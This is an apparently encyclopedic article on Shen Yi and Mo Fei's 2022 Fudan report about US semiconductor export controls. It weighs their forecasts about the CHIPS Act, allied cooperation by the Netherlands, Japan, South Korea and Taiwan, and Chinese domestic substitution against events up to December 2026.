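# Shen Yi on US semiconductor export controls and chip decoupling

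## Shen Yi and the US chip controls of 2022 to 2024

Shen Yi (沈逸) is a professor of international politics at Fudan University in Shanghai and a widely followed Chinese commentator on technology and on China's rivalry with the United States. Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep the most advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. It has mainly used export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Shen's fullest known statement on the subject is "From 'Prevention' to 'Containment'", a report he wrote in autumn 2022 with Mo Fei (莫非), a doctoral candidate, for the Fudan Development Institute, a university think tank. It examines the securitisation of US chip policy, which means treating an economic matter as one of national security and putting cost and efficiency second.

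### Posts, research and audience

Fudan University lists Shen in its Department of International Politics and gives his research fields as information technology and international security, media and diplomacy, and national information security strategy. He directs the university's research centre on cyberspace governance, the rules that states and companies make for the internet and data. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles, he has also run Fudan's research centre on the BRICS countries. He approaches semiconductors as a scholar of security and the state, and his listed fields do not include chip engineering or industrial economics.

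That background shows in his earlier writing on technology. In *安全隐私 治理绩效 AI时代各国如何取舍*, a newspaper essay on how countries used AI and big data against Covid-19, Shen (2020) argued that inventions only make better government possible, and that people and sovereign states decide what comes of them. His example was the United States, which led the world in information technology and capital but had 26% of confirmed cases and 23% of deaths, with under 5% of the world's population. He also rejected splitting up the global internet as an answer to online threats. Two years later, he and Mo similarly doubted whether the US government could steer a large industry and wanted China to stay open to the world.

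Shen reaches far more people as a commentator than as an academic. In autumn 2022, Sinification, a newsletter of translated Chinese policy writing, reported that he had almost two million followers on Weibo, China's main microblogging service, and regularly published videos and opinion pieces. A few months later, Sinification's *The 'Spy' Balloon and US-China Relations* put the figure at over two million and placed him "among the more hawkish scholars in China". He also writes for newspapers and appears on CGTN, the international channel of China's state broadcaster.

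He also provokes public arguments. In 2021, during the worst of India's Covid-19 outbreak, a Weibo account of the Communist Party's law-enforcement commission posted a picture of Indian funeral pyres beside one of a Chinese rocket launch. China Digital Times recorded that Shen praised the comparison in crude terms. Hu Xijin, then editor of the nationalist *Global Times*, objected that official accounts should show sympathy, and many of Shen's supporters called Hu a foreign lapdog. Shen has written that the FBI questioned him and that the United States revoked his visa in 2018. *'Visa cancellations absurd'* (Fan, 2019) reports that some 30 Chinese scholars had their US visas cancelled or put under review that year.

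### How an AI chip comes about, and who supplies what

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. These operations are most of the work in training and running an AI model. A developer with fewer or slower chips has less processing power, usually called compute, for that work.

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia first design the chip. They use specialised software to arrange tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, and to test the layout. Most design companies own no factory, so they send the design to a contract manufacturer, which builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, one machine lays down a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then prints the circuit pattern on the coating with light, and other machines etch the pattern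 into the film and check for faults. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times. Finally, it cuts up the disc and mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it working.

Lithography is the hardest step to replace. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns, which fit more transistors on a chip. The most capable of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each chip then takes longer to make and more of them are faulty. The Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV machines on the market, and by the end of 2024 it had not delivered one to a Chinese customer.

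| Step | Leading suppliers, 2022 to 2024 | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD; Huawei | United States; China |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence; Siemens | United States; Germany |
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon and Canon (no EUV) | Netherlands; Japan |
| Machines for deposition, etching and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
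| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC; Samsung; Intel | Taiwan; South Korea; United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

A chipmaker needs every item in this table. If it cannot get one kind of machine, buying more of another does not help, and only two or three companies in the world sell several of the machines. A handful of suppliers, or the governments that license them, can therefore stop a buyer as large as China. Lu (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Concrete Measures in the U.S.–China Tech War*, a master's thesis from National Taiwan University, locates American strength upstream, in design tools and high-end equipment, rather than in the factories.

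US law lets the government use that upstream position to control goods that never enter the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can demand a licence for an item made abroad if the maker used certain American technology or equipment. TSMC's factories in Taiwan run partly on American machines, so a Chinese company that designs its own AI chip and orders it from TSMC may still need US permission. Shen and Mo described the United States as holding the position of power in semiconductors and China as being at a disadvantage, but they questioned how long that could last.

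### The measures, from August 2022 to December 2024

The Chinese scholars Zhang and Tang (2023), in *拜登政府的芯片产业政策*, divide the Biden administration's chip policy into support for domestic industry, cooperation with allies and export controls. The first large step, the CHIPS and Science Act (the CHIPS Act), was mainly industrial support. President Biden signed it on 9 August 2022. It provides about $52 billion for the chip industry, including $39 billion to build and equip factories in the United States. According to the Chinese magazine Digital Economy (2025), $37 billion of the factory money is for advanced chips and $2 billion is for older types.

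The money comes with conditions on business in China. *Sourcing Requirements and U.S. Technological Competitiveness*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two of them. The Commerce Department can reclaim a grant if the recipient materially expands its chipmaking capacity in a "foreign country of concern", a category that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It can also reclaim the grant if the recipient engages in certain joint research or technology licensing with entities tied to those countries. The limit on expansion lasts ten years, with exceptions for older kinds of chip. Companies that already had factories in China, such as Samsung and TSMC, therefore had to weigh American money against their freedom to expand there.

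In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China and Russia. The orders covered Nvidia's A100, then its standard chip for AI training, its upcoming H100, and AMD's MI250. The companies made the orders public on 31 August. Shen and Mo refer to "the latest US chip sanctions" of 1 September, which are almost certainly the same orders.

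On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, replaced these letters with general rules, the October 2022 controls. They restricted China's access both to advanced AI chips and to the means of making advanced chips itself. For finished chips the bureau set two tests, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both:

- Processing: operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, come to 4,800 or more.
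- Connection: the chip exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The A100 met both tests. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connection speed is exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The other half of the October 2022 controls covered chip factories. Exporters needed a licence to supply equipment to any plant in China making processors at roughly the 14-nanometre generation or better, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or storage chips of 128 layers or more. American citizens and residents needed a licence to give such plants any help, which led US toolmakers to pull engineers out of Chinese factories within days. The bureau also used the foreign direct product rule to extend the controls to advanced chips made in other countries for China and to chips bound for Chinese supercomputers.

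The two-part test for chips had an obvious gap, because it restricted only chips that met both criteria. Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, left its processing score at 4,992, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100 and called that version the H800. Both were legal and, for many purposes, nearly as good as the originals.

The bureau closed the gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the connection test, so a score of 4,800 alone now required a licence, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rules. It also added a measure of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Without this measure, buyers could have wired together many small, dense chips. The update also extended licensing to more than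 40 further countries, to make resale to China harder, and to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It widened the list of restricted equipment as well. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay under the new limits, and US policy on that chip changed direction more than once in 2025.

On 2 December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese AI chips would need, including memory made in South Korea with American technology. Huawei could design its own processor and have it made in China, but it still depended on foreign memory. The new rules also controlled 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software, and added 140 companies to the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that cannot receive listed goods without a licence. Most of the 140 were Chinese, and many made chip equipment. Earlier rules had mainly restricted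 the factories that use such equipment, but these additions also restricted the companies trying to build Chinese replacements.

### Washington's reasons

The US government justified the controls first on military grounds. Advanced chips and supercomputers help design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, break codes, and run the AI systems that armed forces use for targeting and intelligence. Officials pointed to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies and universities are expected to share technology with the armed forces. On that view, a licence system that trusted civilian buyers would not keep chips from military use, since a chip that trains a shopping assistant can also train a targeting system. The bureau also cited surveillance and human rights abuses.

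A second reason for the controls was leadership in AI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This aim is broader than denying weapons to an army, and it lends some support to the Chinese complaint that the controls are also meant to hold back China's economy. American officials denied that this was their aim and described the controls as narrow.

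The CHIPS Act was also meant to make the United States less dependent on factories in East Asia, above all in Taiwan. *Resilience Without Decoupling* (Mayar 2026), a paper by a US policy fellow, calls this aim resilience and distinguishes it from denial, the effort to keep technology from a rival. It criticises US policy for often conflating the two. The conditions on CHIPS Act grants, for example, discourage investment in China with money intended to strengthen American supply, and so push towards decoupling, the separation of the two countries' supply chains.

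### The 2022 report and the other sources

Shen and Mo wrote before most of these measures existed. Thomas des Garets Geddes, the founder of Sinification, who translated parts of the 2022 report into English, judged that they finished it in September 2022, and the text supports this date. They treat the orders to Nvidia and AMD as the newest sanctions and write that the Biden administration "plans to further strengthen export controls" on AI and chip manufacturing. They also cite a study of the CHIPS Act that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published that September. The study was probably *Rewire* (2022), dated 19 September. If so, they were still writing less than three weeks before the October 2022 controls.

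The 2022 report therefore predates those controls and does not assess them. This is easy to miss because the website ChinaTalk published the translation some weeks after the controls came out. When Shen and Mo discuss a "ban", they mean orders affecting a few products from two companies, not the later rules against whole classes of chips and equipment.

Searches have not found the Chinese original, so this account relies on the English selection. Des Garets Geddes chose the passages, shortened some of them and added explanations in square brackets. He also opened with his own list of the main arguments, which is sometimes worded more strongly than the passages he translated, so quoting it as Shen's words would slightly misrepresent him. For example, the list credits China with "financial firepower", while the translated passages discuss political will, industrial policy and production capacity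 but do not mention how much money China can spend.

Mo was a research assistant at Shen's centre, and the translation does not show which of them wrote what, so its claims belong to both. Other scholars' views are easy to confuse with theirs. The same ChinaTalk page carries comments by experts at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies on the US National Security Strategy of October 2022, and one of them, Sun Haiyong, like Shen and Mo, predicts that American pressure will spur Chinese innovation. At Fudan, Zhao (2023), in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压*, names disputes with allies and with chip companies as constraints on US policy, which is close to what Shen and Mo had argued a year earlier.

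Shen has kept publishing, mostly on other subjects. In a 2023 interview with CGTN, he called for China to develop its information and telecommunications industry and to balance security with development, but did not mention chips. *以共商共建共享作答时代之问*, his essay on Xi Jinping's 2026 speech for the Communist Party's 105th anniversary, is about global governance and criticises unilateralism and protectionism in general terms. It is unclear how freely he writes. Sinification observed in early 2023 that published Chinese opinion on the balloon affair, including Shen's, tended to follow the official line. His public statements are good evidence of the case a prominent nationalist scholar wanted to make, but weaker evidence of what he or the Chinese government privately expected the controls to do.

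## The 2022 report on the CHIPS Act and US allies

Much of the 2022 report is about what the US government would do next and whether it would succeed. Readers can now compare its forecasts with four years of events.

### Why they expected one restriction after another

Shen and Mo start from the premise that China wants to grow stronger through peaceful economic development, while the United States wants to "lock up" China's rise and keep it dependent. They therefore see the rivalry as mainly a contest over economic development and good government at home, and only secondarily over military power. American policymakers, they argue, reduced this broad contest to a technological battle and assumed that a series of technology policies could win it quickly and at low cost.

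Chips suited this way of thinking because they were one of the few sources of economic leverage the United States still had over China. A restriction on chips produces a visible result, so chips became a symbol of American superiority and an outlet for worry about China. In Shen and Mo's account, each new restriction relieves the worry for a time, but the worry builds up again, presumably because chips are only a small part of the rivalry. When it reaches "a certain level", it drives policymakers to the next restriction. Shen and Mo thought domestic politics also encouraged the restrictions, because the technical detail left the debate to a small elite in Washington and hurting China was useful in the elections of 2022 and 2024.

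If this is right, restrictions should keep coming whether or not the last one worked. The record up to the end of 2024 fits, with large packages in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It also fits a plainer explanation, that later packages fixed gaps in earlier ones. The 2023 package, for example, closed the gap that Nvidia had used to sell the A800. McGuire (2025) gives another reason in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. The first Trump administration cut off the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, which nearly put it out of business, and restricted SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020. He says Biden's officials saw the effect and decided wider controls were worthwhile. McGuire worked on these policies in government and has an interest in presenting them as deliberate, but his account explains the sequence at least as well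 as anxiety does.

In 2025, the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule on screening orders for advanced chips and let Nvidia resume sales of the H20. The anxiety account fits this loosening poorly, and bargaining explains it better. In *美国的对华出口限制，已经失效？*, an analysis for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, Clague (2026) argues that governments have weakened the controls by using them as leverage in negotiations.

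Pressure rose again in 2026. In June, China's commerce ministry complained about a US move to close "loopholes" in the chip rules, TMTPost reported. In August, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to restore the screening rule, according to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. In November, members of Congress renewed their calls for tighter limits on AI chips after allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to a question Reuters asked at a foreign ministry briefing, which Yicai reported. The November episode resembles what Shen and Mo described, because the demand followed from a scandal rather than any change in Chinese chipmaking. But calls from legislators are not restrictions, and Shen and Mo never say how much anxiety it takes to produce a new measure, which makes their account hard to refute.

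### The case against the CHIPS Act

Shen and Mo doubted that the CHIPS Act would bring much chipmaking back to the United States, because the country had lost factories in the de-industrialisation of the late twentieth century and most of its chip companies owned no factories. They considered federal funding of a little over $50 billion clearly too small to change where the world makes its chips. They relied on the September 2022 study by the Center for a New American Security. As they summarise it, the study found that the Act's incentives were far from sufficient to close the cost gap with East Asia across the industry.

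They gave even more weight to customers. If American chips cost more, somebody has to pay the difference, and they expected the "pull" of buyers to matter more than the "push" of government. They cautioned that the measures still had to be put into practice, and that business as usual might return once the excitement had passed. They were blunter about the US government's ability to steer a large industry, finding its record since the 1980s unpromising.

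Their figure for the money leaves out the Act's tax credit, which was worth 25% of what chipmakers invest in American plants and had no overall cap. In 2025 Congress raised it to 35% for plants on which construction begins by the end of 2026. Digital Economy lists the grants as first announced: $8.5 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.4 billion for Samsung and $6.14 billion for Micron. It counts 14 factories that such companies had promised to build or convert, the most advanced at the 3-nanometre generation. The final contracts of late 2024 reduced Intel's grant to about $7.9 billion and Samsung's to about $4.7 billion. Intel had received only $2.2 billion by August 2025, when the government put the remaining $5.7 billion towards buying a stake of about 10% in the company.

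TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona plant in late 2024, and Intel's newest Arizona plant was running by October 2025. Other plants have been delayed, including Intel's first Ohio factory, which is now due to open in 2030 or 2031. In 2025 TSMC still had to send the AI processors it made in Arizona to Taiwan to be packaged with their memory. The Act has changed little for older kinds of chip. McGuire puts the US share of chips at the 28-nanometre generation or older at 4%, while China's was 34% in 2023 and may reach 47% by 2027. Shen and Mo were right that one law would not rearrange the industry within a few years, but companies have built more capacity for advanced chips in the United States than their report would have led readers to expect.

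The doubt that buyers would pay more for American-made chips has held up less well, at least for AI chips. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that processors from TSMC's Arizona factory would cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan, but AMD still ordered them. AI processors sell at high margins, so the companies that order them from TSMC can absorb the extra cost more easily than a maker of cheap phones could. The Trump administration had also threatened tariffs on imported chips, which gave companies a reason to pay more for American ones.

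### The New York factories and the Dalian licences

One of the largest planned factory projects collapsed in December 2026, partly because of the export controls. Solidigm, the US subsidiary of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion, and possibly $100 billion over time, on two factories in Marcy, New York. They would have made NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and data centres. SK Hynix wanted to raise output at its existing plant in Dalian, in north-eastern China, and use the revenue to help pay for the New York factories. The expansion in Dalian required American machines, and AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported in early November that US officials were holding up the licences.

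SK Hynix and US officials disagreed over what counts as expansion. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, explains that the Commerce Department widened SK Hynix's standing permission to equip its Chinese plants in 2023 and revoked it at the end of 2025. It was replaced by annual licences that limit quantities and allow certain equipment, but not machines that would upgrade a plant's technology or enlarge its capacity. SK Hynix said it only wanted to fill an existing, empty cleanroom in Dalian, but US officials saw a possible expansion or upgrade.

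Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December and said it was considering sites around the world, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to clear a path for the investment. China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) adds that the county's chief official mentioned the missing licences and a federal tax credit that expires at the end of the year. A slowdown in the NAND market also contributed.

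Three weeks earlier Wang Yong (2026), a professor at Peking University, had presented the dispute in *限制中国，却让“美国卡住了美国”* as a case of America obstructing America. Wang argued that restricting China and bringing factories home work against each other, because companies use profits from one country to build in another. SK Hynix is a good example, and Mayar described the same conflict as one between denial and resilience. Shen and Mo came close to this argument when they accused the Biden administration of strengthening itself at the expense of others. But their case against the Act rests on money, costs, customers and government capacity, and they did not foresee that the controls would help to stop an American factory.

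### South Korea and Taiwan

Shen and Mo thought the United States was asking its allies to give up too much. It drew money and skills from their chip companies to make up for its own weaknesses in manufacturing, and it also wanted the allies to stop working with China. Each ally had its own semiconductor strategy, so Shen and Mo did not expect any of them to sacrifice its interests to Washington's.

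They thought South Korea could not simply decouple from China, its largest chip market, and described it as ambivalent about "Chip 4", a proposed alliance with the United States, Japan and Taiwan. SK Hynix's wish to expand in Dalian four years later suggests that they judged Korean interests correctly. But South Korea's reluctance to decouple did not get SK Hynix the machines it needed to expand. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* records that soon after October 2022 the Commerce Department gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year permissions to keep equipping their advanced plants in China. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, who was in charge of export controls, said that a cap on how far those plants could advance would probably follow. As long as the factories run on American machines, US officials can limit them without South Korea's agreement.

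Shen and Mo wrote that Taiwan invested in American factories to win US political support, but that its chip industry disliked the US strategy. They said Taiwan still had "illusions" about its "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for its chips protects it from attack, and therefore did not want the United States to become self-sufficient. In practice, the Taiwanese government publicly supported enforcement of the October 2022 controls, and TSMC took the American subsidy and built in Arizona. Enforcement has been imperfect. According to Sputnik, chips TSMC made for the Chinese designer Sophgo ended up in AI processors sold by Huawei. That was a failure to check the end user, and is weak evidence about whether Taiwan was willing to cooperate.

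### The Netherlands and Japan

In the 2022 report, Shen and Mo wrote that the Biden administration had pressed Japan's Nikon, as well as ASML, to stop selling DUV machines to China, and that the Japanese had refused. They concluded that "there is a limit to such cooperation" because of the pull of the Chinese market and allies' concern about American technological dominance. They cite no source for the refusal in the translated passages. The claim may have been accurate in September 2022, but it was soon out of date.

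US officials took the risk of allied refusal seriously. When they issued the October 2022 controls without the allies, they left a gap in the Chinese market. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could have developed replacements for the American machines and sold them there without competition. CSIS estimates that Chinese factories might have recovered in a year or two with that help, whereas China alone would probably have needed decades. In late January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed not to fill the gap and to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines. Some officials preferred to call this an understanding because details were still open.

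The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. In March 2023 it announced licence requirements for the most advanced immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by placing a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. Clarke, in *Japan adds to chipmaking equipment export restrictions*, reported that Japan's trade ministry had announced controls on 23 types of equipment, including lithography. They took effect on 23 July 2023, within a year of the 2022 report, and restricted Nikon when it needed new customers. Raaijmakers and van Gerven (2023), in *Japan’s export restrictions threaten to marginalize Nikon in top litho segment*, noted that one North American customer had accounted for more than 80% of Nikon's sales in the relevant class of machine, and that Nikon had hinted it was losing Intel.

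Both governments tightened their controls further. GigaLaw's *Netherlands Limits ASML's Chip Exports to China After U.S. Restrictions* records that the Dutch partly revoked ASML's licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i to China. In September 2024 they extended licensing to two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, which the US had restricted on its own authority the year before. China's commerce ministry blamed American coercion, but the step also served Dutch interests. Van Gerven (2024), in *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*, points out that it gave the Netherlands control over licences for ASML's entire immersion range, control it had previously shared with Washington. Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024), in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*, had reported Chinese threats and Toyota's fear of being caught up in the dispute, but Japan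 still drafted a wider control list in early 2025.

Searches have found no comment by Shen on the Dutch or Japanese decisions. Zhang and Welch (2023), in *Elite China Reacts to Export Controls*, collected other Chinese responses to the January 2023 deal. The chip analyst Gu Wenjun, for example, argued that the two countries had acted under American pressure and still wanted to sell China equipment for older chips. Gu advised Chinese companies to keep working with them.

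### How much the allies gave up

The Netherlands and Japan gave up less than it seemed by agreeing to the export controls. When the Dutch announced their licence requirements in March 2023, ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it expected no material effect on its results. Its sales to China in 2024 came to nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They calculate that Chinese buyers took about 90 of the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped that year. McGuire puts Chinese purchases at 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Chinese factories were buying before the rules tightened, and the slow Dutch timetable gave them time to do so.

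American critics point to several gaps in the allied rules. The allies bar China's most advanced factories from buying certain advanced tools, but still let those factories buy ordinary ones and mostly allow allied companies to maintain machines there. Allied companies also sell components to Chinese toolmakers. A congressional investigation that McGuire cites found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms could not supply. Their total revenue from China grew by only half. This is the backfilling that the 2023 deal was supposed to prevent, and good evidence for Shen and Mo's view that cooperation has limits. The allied companies' large overall sales to China are weaker evidence, because the three leading American toolmakers also sold more than $20 billion of equipment there in 2024.

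The US government could have put more pressure on its allies. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines, nearly all of which depend on American technology. It exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, while continuing to ask them for stricter rules. McGuire wants to suspend the exemption until they match the American controls.

### The 2026 dispute over the MATCH Act

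In April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress proposed to end this patience with the MATCH Act, which would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to China and the servicing of those already there. The servicing ban could matter more in the short run, because the machines need specialist maintenance about every six months and ASML often provides it. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, allies would have 150 days to align their rules before the US government imposed its own.

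Estimates of the cost to ASML vary widely. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, while an analyst quoted in Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026) expected a single-digit percentage loss. ASML already expected China's share of its sales to fall from a third in 2025 to about 20% in 2026.

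The Dutch government has objected to the bill since May, when its trade minister criticised the bill's reach over foreign companies and warned of damage to their market position. These objections resemble the two motives Shen and Mo gave for allied reluctance. In November the government formally rejected the bill, and *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it considered such pressure between partners unacceptable. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026), from a state outlet with an interest in showing Western division, adds that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner also voiced serious concerns.

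None of them has rejected export controls as such. In Beijing on 25 November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said the Netherlands must make its own decisions about them, which leaves room to tighten its rules again. The MATCH Act was still a proposal on 4 December, so the Dutch government has not yet had to choose between protecting ASML's Chinese business and meeting a binding American deadline.

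## The case for replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones

Shen and Mo accepted that US bans would hinder Chinese industry in the short term, but expected the bans to strengthen it later. Their prediction depends on domestic substitution, which means replacing foreign chips, tools and software with Chinese ones.

### How a ban could help Chinese suppliers

Chinese companies were already making rival products in 2022, Shen and Mo write, but better and more mature American ones held them back. A US ban removes that competition from the Chinese market, so the Chinese companies win more orders, spend the income on research and make better products. Once China has its own alternatives, Shen and Mo expect its "superior production capacity" to let it rewrite the rules of the industry. American pressure would then produce a stronger rival that is harder to contain.

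Des Garets Geddes added the step from sales to research in a bracketed note; it is not in their own words. His reading is plausible, because they call the discomfort of the bans the best possible stimulus for upgrading. But the stimulus could also be fear of the next ban or more government attention.

This is a version of the infant-industry argument, which holds that young companies should be protected from imports until they can compete. The usual objection is that protected companies have less reason to improve. Here the protection comes from US export controls, so Beijing cannot threaten to withdraw it from companies that fail to improve. Washington can also lift the controls at any time, as it did for Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

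Chinese buyers had been avoiding Chinese suppliers. Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, writes in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States* that the toolmaker AMEC built China's first etching machines for chips but had to sell them to Taiwanese companies because mainland ones would not buy them. Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, sent its orders to TSMC. According to Lu, Chinese chipmakers turned to domestic tools and materials only after US sanctions hit them.

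### An invented example

The companies and figures in this example are invented. A Chinese company sells 20,000 AI chips a year at 50,000 yuan each and spends a fifth of its sales on research. An American rival sells 80,000 better chips in China. The US government then bans those sales, and half of them would go to the Chinese company if nothing prevented it.

| Situation | Chips sold | Sales (million yuan) | Research budget (million yuan) |
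|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| After the ban, with no obstacles | 60,000 | 3,000 | 600 |
| The factory can make only 30,000 chips | 30,000 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Most customers still find foreign chips | 25,000 | 1,250 | 250 |
| The factory cannot get tools or spare parts | 10,000 | 500 | 100 |

Without chipmaking tools, the company ends up with less money for research than before the ban. Shen and Mo wrote about bans on finished chips, before the October 2022 controls extended the restrictions to these tools. A ban on tools protects Chinese toolmakers from foreign competition in the same way, but Chinese chip factories then have more trouble meeting the new demand for their chips.

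Customers have found many ways to keep buying foreign chips. They could legally buy the slower versions that Nvidia made for China, and some bought restricted chips on the black market. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites vendors in Shenzhen who described sales of hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. Clague reports that US authorities had shrunk this black market by June 2026. If so, American enforcement is now giving Chinese chipmakers more of the protection that Shen and Mo described.

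### Political will and the advice to Beijing

Shen and Mo write that a ban can succeed only if the target's political will is so weak that it gives up the industry immediately. They argue that China does not meet this condition because it has the will to continue and an unmatched capacity for industrial policy.

This standard for American success is too high, because a ban can also work by causing delay. US officials wanted as large a lead as possible, and they would still have had one if a determined China reached its goal ten years late. Shen and Mo partly concede this, writing that the bans create a period in which the United States could pull ahead in AI and advanced manufacturing, though they doubt that it will.

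They advise Chinese policy analysts to stay calm and to compare a US measure's intended effects with its actual effects. They say the government should refine its countermeasures while keeping China open to trade. American companies would then keep making money in China, and Beijing could use the market and those profits as leverage and, "when necessary, a strategic weapon".

The advice conflicts with their forecast, because American companies have less to lose in China as Chinese chips replace American ones. US bans also reduce those companies' sales there. Beijing did use its market in May 2023, when it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. Beijing's most effective countermeasure so far had little to do with American profits. Clague recounts that China threatened in 2025 to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American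 manufacturers need. In October the United States suspended, for at least a year, a rule extending its controls to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, and China dropped its restrictions in exchange.

### Lu Feng's closed supply chain

Lu Feng, writing around the end of 2022, was less willing to rely on American bans to get foreign chips replaced. He observed that China had companies at almost every step of chipmaking, but each traded mainly with foreigners. The United States could therefore cut them off one at a time. He wanted a supply chain that could run entirely within China.

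Lu Feng proposed starting with chips of the 28-nanometre generation. Factories would first replace American equipment with Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and European machines, and later replace all foreign equipment. Once the 28-nanometre line worked, they would move on to 14. Critics called this backward because Huawei already used 7-nanometre chips, but Lu answered that the ability to develop technology matters more than its current level. Mature chips, those of 28 nanometres and above, also made up nearly 61% of world capacity in 2021, while those below 10 nanometres made up only 2%. A body reporting directly to the Communist Party's leadership, modelled on the one that ran China's nuclear weapons programme, would make the companies work together. The companies would still have to make products that could compete on price and performance.

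Lu Feng also wanted China to restrict demand whenever the United States restricted supply. If ASML stopped selling its best machines to China, for example, China should block its ordinary ones, which would open the market to Chinese lithography. Beijing would then be deliberately imposing the protection that Shen and Mo describe. Lu overestimated how much this would hurt foreign companies. He writes that Nvidia and Qualcomm earn more than 70% of their revenue in China, but Nvidia reported about a quarter in the year to January 2022.

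The three scholars all think sanctions bring Chinese suppliers customers they could not win before, trust the state to organise an industry, and see China's market as a weapon. None of them wants full decoupling. Lu Feng calls it bad for everyone and recommends seeking cooperation in the midst of struggle. He has a plan for factories, but the translated passages of the 2022 report do not specify which chips or machines China should make first.

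His first stage has gone fairly well. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that China's contract chipmakers ran at full capacity in the first half of 2026, raised prices and made money on mature chips, largely by selling to Chinese customers. They had not closed the gap in lithography, high-end measuring equipment or the most advanced chips. Using non-American machines as a stopgap became harder once the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls.

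Starting with mature chips may also hold Chinese toolmakers back. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, explains that the American company KLA improves its measuring machines with data from the advanced factories that use them. Chinese toolmakers that supply only older factories do not get this data and could fall further behind.

### The Mate 60 Pro and the foreign tools behind it

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone that many Chinese commentators took as proof that the controls had failed. HiSilicon had designed its processor, and SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre process called N+2. Since 2020 the US government had been trying to stop SMIC from making chips more advanced than 10 nanometres. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* calls the chip a legitimate breakthrough, although TSMC had reached the same generation by 2018.

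Part of this story fits Shen and Mo's argument well. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei had sold 240 million phones in 2019, and in early 2023 it hoped to sell just 30 million that year. The company kept operating, and SMIC received orders that would otherwise probably have gone to TSMC.

The phone is much weaker evidence that China could replace foreign tools. Industry experts told CSIS that all Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre factory needs. HiSilicon most likely used pirated American design software, and the phone's memory came from SK Hynix. SMIC had been developing N+2 since at least early 2020, before the October 2022 controls.

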